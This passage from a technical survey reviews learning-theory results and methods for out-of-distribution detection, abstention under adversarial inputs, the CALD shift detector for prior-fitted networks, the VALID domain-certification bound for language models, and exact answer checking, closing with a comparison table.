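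*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the limits on the candidate rules and lets the required sample size depend on the distributions. Detection still can't be learned in general, because infinitely many distributions fit any finite sample. For example, a thousand temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees don't show whether 14.37126 is a possible reading or falls in a tiny gap in the distribution. Detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions, such as a known minimum distance between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data has helpful properties like this.

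When the generator is available, only one in-scope distribution is possible. Fang and colleagues prove a result for any finite list of in-scope distributions, which includes a list of one. Detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on that distribution and on every out-of-scope distribution that might accompany it. If the in-scope and out-of-scope distributions don't overlap, the membership check is such a rule, so nothing remains to be learned.

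The generator doesn't help when the distributions overlap. These theorems also don't account for computing time, so there may be no fast program that can apply the perfect rule.

### Refusing single inputs or whole test sets

A learner can do more if it sees some unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to refuse. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, assume that the correct labelling rule stays the same between training and use, and that it belongs to a known class with VC dimension d. The learner gets n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, which can come from any distribution. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

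1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule remains.

This works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If the classifier still made many mistakes on accepted test inputs, the correct rule would match it on the training examples and differ from it on those inputs, so the search would continue.

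With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm accepts and mislabels at most a share 2ε of test inputs, and refuses at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

ε is about 3.4 percent for d = 10, a million examples of each kind and 99 percent confidence. The theory sets no fixed limit on how many test inputs the learner refuses, because refusing all of them may be right if they are all unlike the training data.

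Seeing the test inputs in advance is essential because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can send it a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, so a gate that judges requests one at a time would miss the attack, but the cluster is noticeable when the inputs are viewed together.

The bound is also weak for large models. With d at one million, reducing ε to 1 percent takes more than 2 trillion examples of each kind. A generator can supply unlimited labelled training examples but not real requests. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when an adversary picks the test set, learning some classes of rules takes at least on the order of d/ε² examples of both kinds.

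Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject only the test set as a whole. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has a low error rate on the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the test distribution equals the training distribution, the learner accepts.

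These methods assume nothing about the test distribution, but they need a training distribution with a convenient form, such as a bell curve or uniformly random bits. The main method compares averages in the test set with those of the training distribution. In uniformly random bits, each bit is 1 half the time and any two bits are both 1 a quarter of the time. If two bits in the test set always match, both are 1 about half the time, so the learner rejects the set. If all such averages up to a certain complexity match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses it as the classifier.

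This gives fairly fast algorithms for some simple rules, including small decision trees, but not for everything that can be learned without a shift. For example, monotone rules are ones where changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from yes to no. With b bits, ordinary learning of these rules takes time exponential in roughly √b, while testable learning takes time exponential in b. A grammar's output rarely has the convenient form these algorithms need, so knowing the grammar isn't enough to make them usable.

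Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting a whole test set is computationally equivalent to picking out the bad inputs if the training distribution can be anything, though the first task sounds easier. A learner that rejects a test set has found some difference between the test and training data. The proof turns that difference into a weak check for single inputs, then strengthens the check by dividing the inputs into regions.

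Efficient learning therefore needs some assumption about the training distribution, even when the rule is a flat boundary between two classes. Without such an assumption, either task is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. For flat boundaries, Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner query the correct label of any input it chooses from the training distribution's support. The makers of a specialist model can often supply these labels. For instance, the calculator routine behind the toy training file can evaluate any expression.

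### What knowing the distribution is worth

The value of knowing the training distribution is easiest to measure when inputs arrive one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of inputs from a fixed distribution into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner answers or abstains on each input, then sees the correct answer. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention does so only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

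*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best guarantee so far for a learner that knows the distribution. On a stream of m inputs, the learner makes at most d·ln(1+m)/ln(4/3) mistakes and an average of at most two wrongful abstentions. With d = 1 and a million inputs, that means at most 48 mistakes.

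The result is much worse if the learner doesn't know the distribution. A theorem in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) implies that, for one class of rules with d = 1, if any learner averages fewer than 50 mistakes over a million inputs, an adversary can make it abstain wrongly more than 300 times on average.

The learner uses the distribution to measure how much it still has to learn. For each new input, it works out how much uncertainty about typical inputs would remain if the answer were yes and if it were no. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains, because this rarely happens with inputs from the known distribution. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that if it is wrong, the mistake removes much of its uncertainty.

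Yu and Blanchard call knowledge of the distribution a strong assumption in practice. A specialist's makers do know the generator's distribution, but the limit on wrongful abstentions then covers only inputs that follow that distribution, and pupils' homework isn't sampled from the generator's grammar. A deployed specialist also seldom receives the correct answers.

### A detector for prior-fitted networks

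Prior-fitted networks are a natural place for a learned detector, since an exact check against their generators refuses so little. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, introduce CALD, which warns when new rows differ from the table of labelled examples that the user supplied. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled rows from the user's data as an "anchor".
2. Take a batch of other rows from the same source and record the network's predictions for them.
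3. Briefly retrain the network's final layers to get the anchor rows right while contradicting those predictions.
4. Record the remaining error on the anchor, restore the original network, and repeat with K batches in all.
5. Do the same with a batch of new rows, and raise an alarm if the anchor error is lower than nearly all the recorded ones.

If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, contradicting the predictions for the new rows damages those for the anchor rows, and the anchor error stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can contradict the predictions for them without damaging those for the anchor rows, and the anchor error falls.

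When the new rows come from the same source, the chance of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K+1), where α is the chosen threshold. With α at 5 percent and K at 50, that is about 7 percent. The bound requires fixing all settings in advance, so it doesn't cover the main experiments, in which Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate partly by looking at shifted data. However, a fixed rate gave similar average detection.

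The tests of CALD covered 14 datasets and two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, with batches of 128 rows. In seven datasets the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of the two networks, CALD detected at least 99 percent of the shifted batches in six of these and 71 percent in the seventh. The choice of network mattered a lot. On one set of medical images, CALD detected every shifted batch with TabICL but only 19 percent with TabPFN. The other seven datasets had harmless shifts. With the better network, CALD raised false alarms on at most 8 percent of batches in four of them, but on at least 92 percent in two others.

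Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the anchor error is lower on average for shifted rows, but they say the theorem covers only severe shifts. The theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. The effect the proof relies on appeared on nine of the ten, so the evidence for CALD on moderate shifts is experimental. They exclude adversarial inputs.

CALD doesn't test whether the user's table resembles the synthetic tables that the network was trained on. If someone gives a credit-scoring service a labelled table of molecules and asks about more molecules of the same kind, CALD should raise no alarm. It can help with reliability but doesn't restrict the subject. It also works on batches, so it can't determine whether to refuse a single row.

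### Bounding foreign answers whatever the prompt

A deployer can also test whether an answer belongs to the intended domain. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* describes VALID, a method that pairs a capable general language model L with a small model G, trained from scratch on text from one domain. For a prompt x:

1. L writes an answer y of N tokens.
2. VALID compares L(y|x), the probability of the answer under L given the prompt, with G(y), its probability under the domain model. It accepts the answer if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold per token.
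3. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in all. After that, VALID declines to answer.

An answer that fails the test never gets out. An answer that passes has L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y), so each attempt produces it with at most that probability. Over T attempts, the probability that the whole system M gives the answer is therefore

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, because G doesn't take it as input, so the bound holds for every possible jailbreak. For a 20-token answer with k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is about 10⁻⁴⁸ if G gives the tokens an average probability of one in a thousand. If G gives each token a probability of one quarter, the bound is 1 and restricts nothing, which is appropriate for an answer within the domain.

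The experiments covered Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10 percent of in-domain answers, 95 percent of the out-of-domain test answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. For medical questions, keeping the bound for every out-of-domain test answer below 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15 percent of in-domain answers. At that limit, the score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent. At a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7 percent.

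Each of VALID's bounds applies to one exact string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, so a tiny bound on each one doesn't show that foreign answers are rare overall. VALID also can't detect an answer that suits a different question. For example, "once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file a tax return, but not to how often to shower.

If an exact generator of permitted answers replaces G, G(y) is zero for every answer outside its support. The bound is then also zero, both for each such answer and for all of them together, whatever the prompt, k or T. A learned G can't achieve this because it normally gives every string some probability. The comparison with L also becomes unnecessary, since a membership check on the answer gives the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover answers inside the support.

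### Checking that the answer is right

A membership check on answers alone gives only weak evidence that they are correct. Every whole number from 0 upwards is the value of some toy expression, so the check would accept any of them as the answer to ((3+4)*2). The check has to cover the question and answer together. The toy generator pairs ((3+4)*2) only with 14, so checking the pair amounts to checking the answer.

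For arithmetic, this takes as much work as doing the sum. Exact checking is more useful when verifying an answer is much easier than finding it:

- **Proofs:** a program can check each step against the rules. In AlphaGeometry the symbolic engine derives every step itself, so a bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't produce a false proof.
- **Plans and puzzles:** a program can carry out the moves and see whether they reach the goal.
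- **Logical formulas and equations:** a program can substitute the proposed values.

Forecasts, moves in Go and estimates of a simulator's settings usually have no quick test of this kind. Even when a problem's solutions are easy to check, some claims about it are hard to verify. For example, it is often hard to confirm that a working plan is the shortest possible, and a proof that a formula has no solution can be extremely long.

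Where exact checking is possible, correctness no longer depends on premise C. A specialist with a hidden weakness returns no answer instead of a wrong one, and it can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than 3 percent. An attacker can still choose problems on which every attempt fails, but this only wastes computing time.

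An exact answer check doesn't restrict use. The value 6,561 for ((9*9)*(9*9)) is correct, so it passes, even though the school doesn't want results above 1,000. The check also can't detect a wrong translation.

### Which failures each check catches

The table assumes that the membership check and the likelihood score are exact, and that the task's answers can be checked exactly. "Domain model" means a method like VALID with a learned G.

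| Failure | Membership check | Likelihood score | Learned detector | Domain model on answers | Exact answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input the generator could never produce | always | always | often | if the answer looks foreign | if the answer is wrong |
| Wrong answer to a rare kind of input | no | sometimes, but also flags long inputs | sometimes | rarely | yes |
| Wrong answer to a common kind of input | no | no | rarely | rarely | yes |
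| Valid input that an attacker chose to cause a mistake | no | rarely | sometimes, in batches | rarely | yes |
| Wrong translation of a request | no | no | rarely | rarely | no |
| Foreign task in a valid input, answered correctly | no | rarely | sometimes | if the answer looks foreign | no |
| Simulator that misdescribes the real process | no | rarely | if real data look different | no | no |
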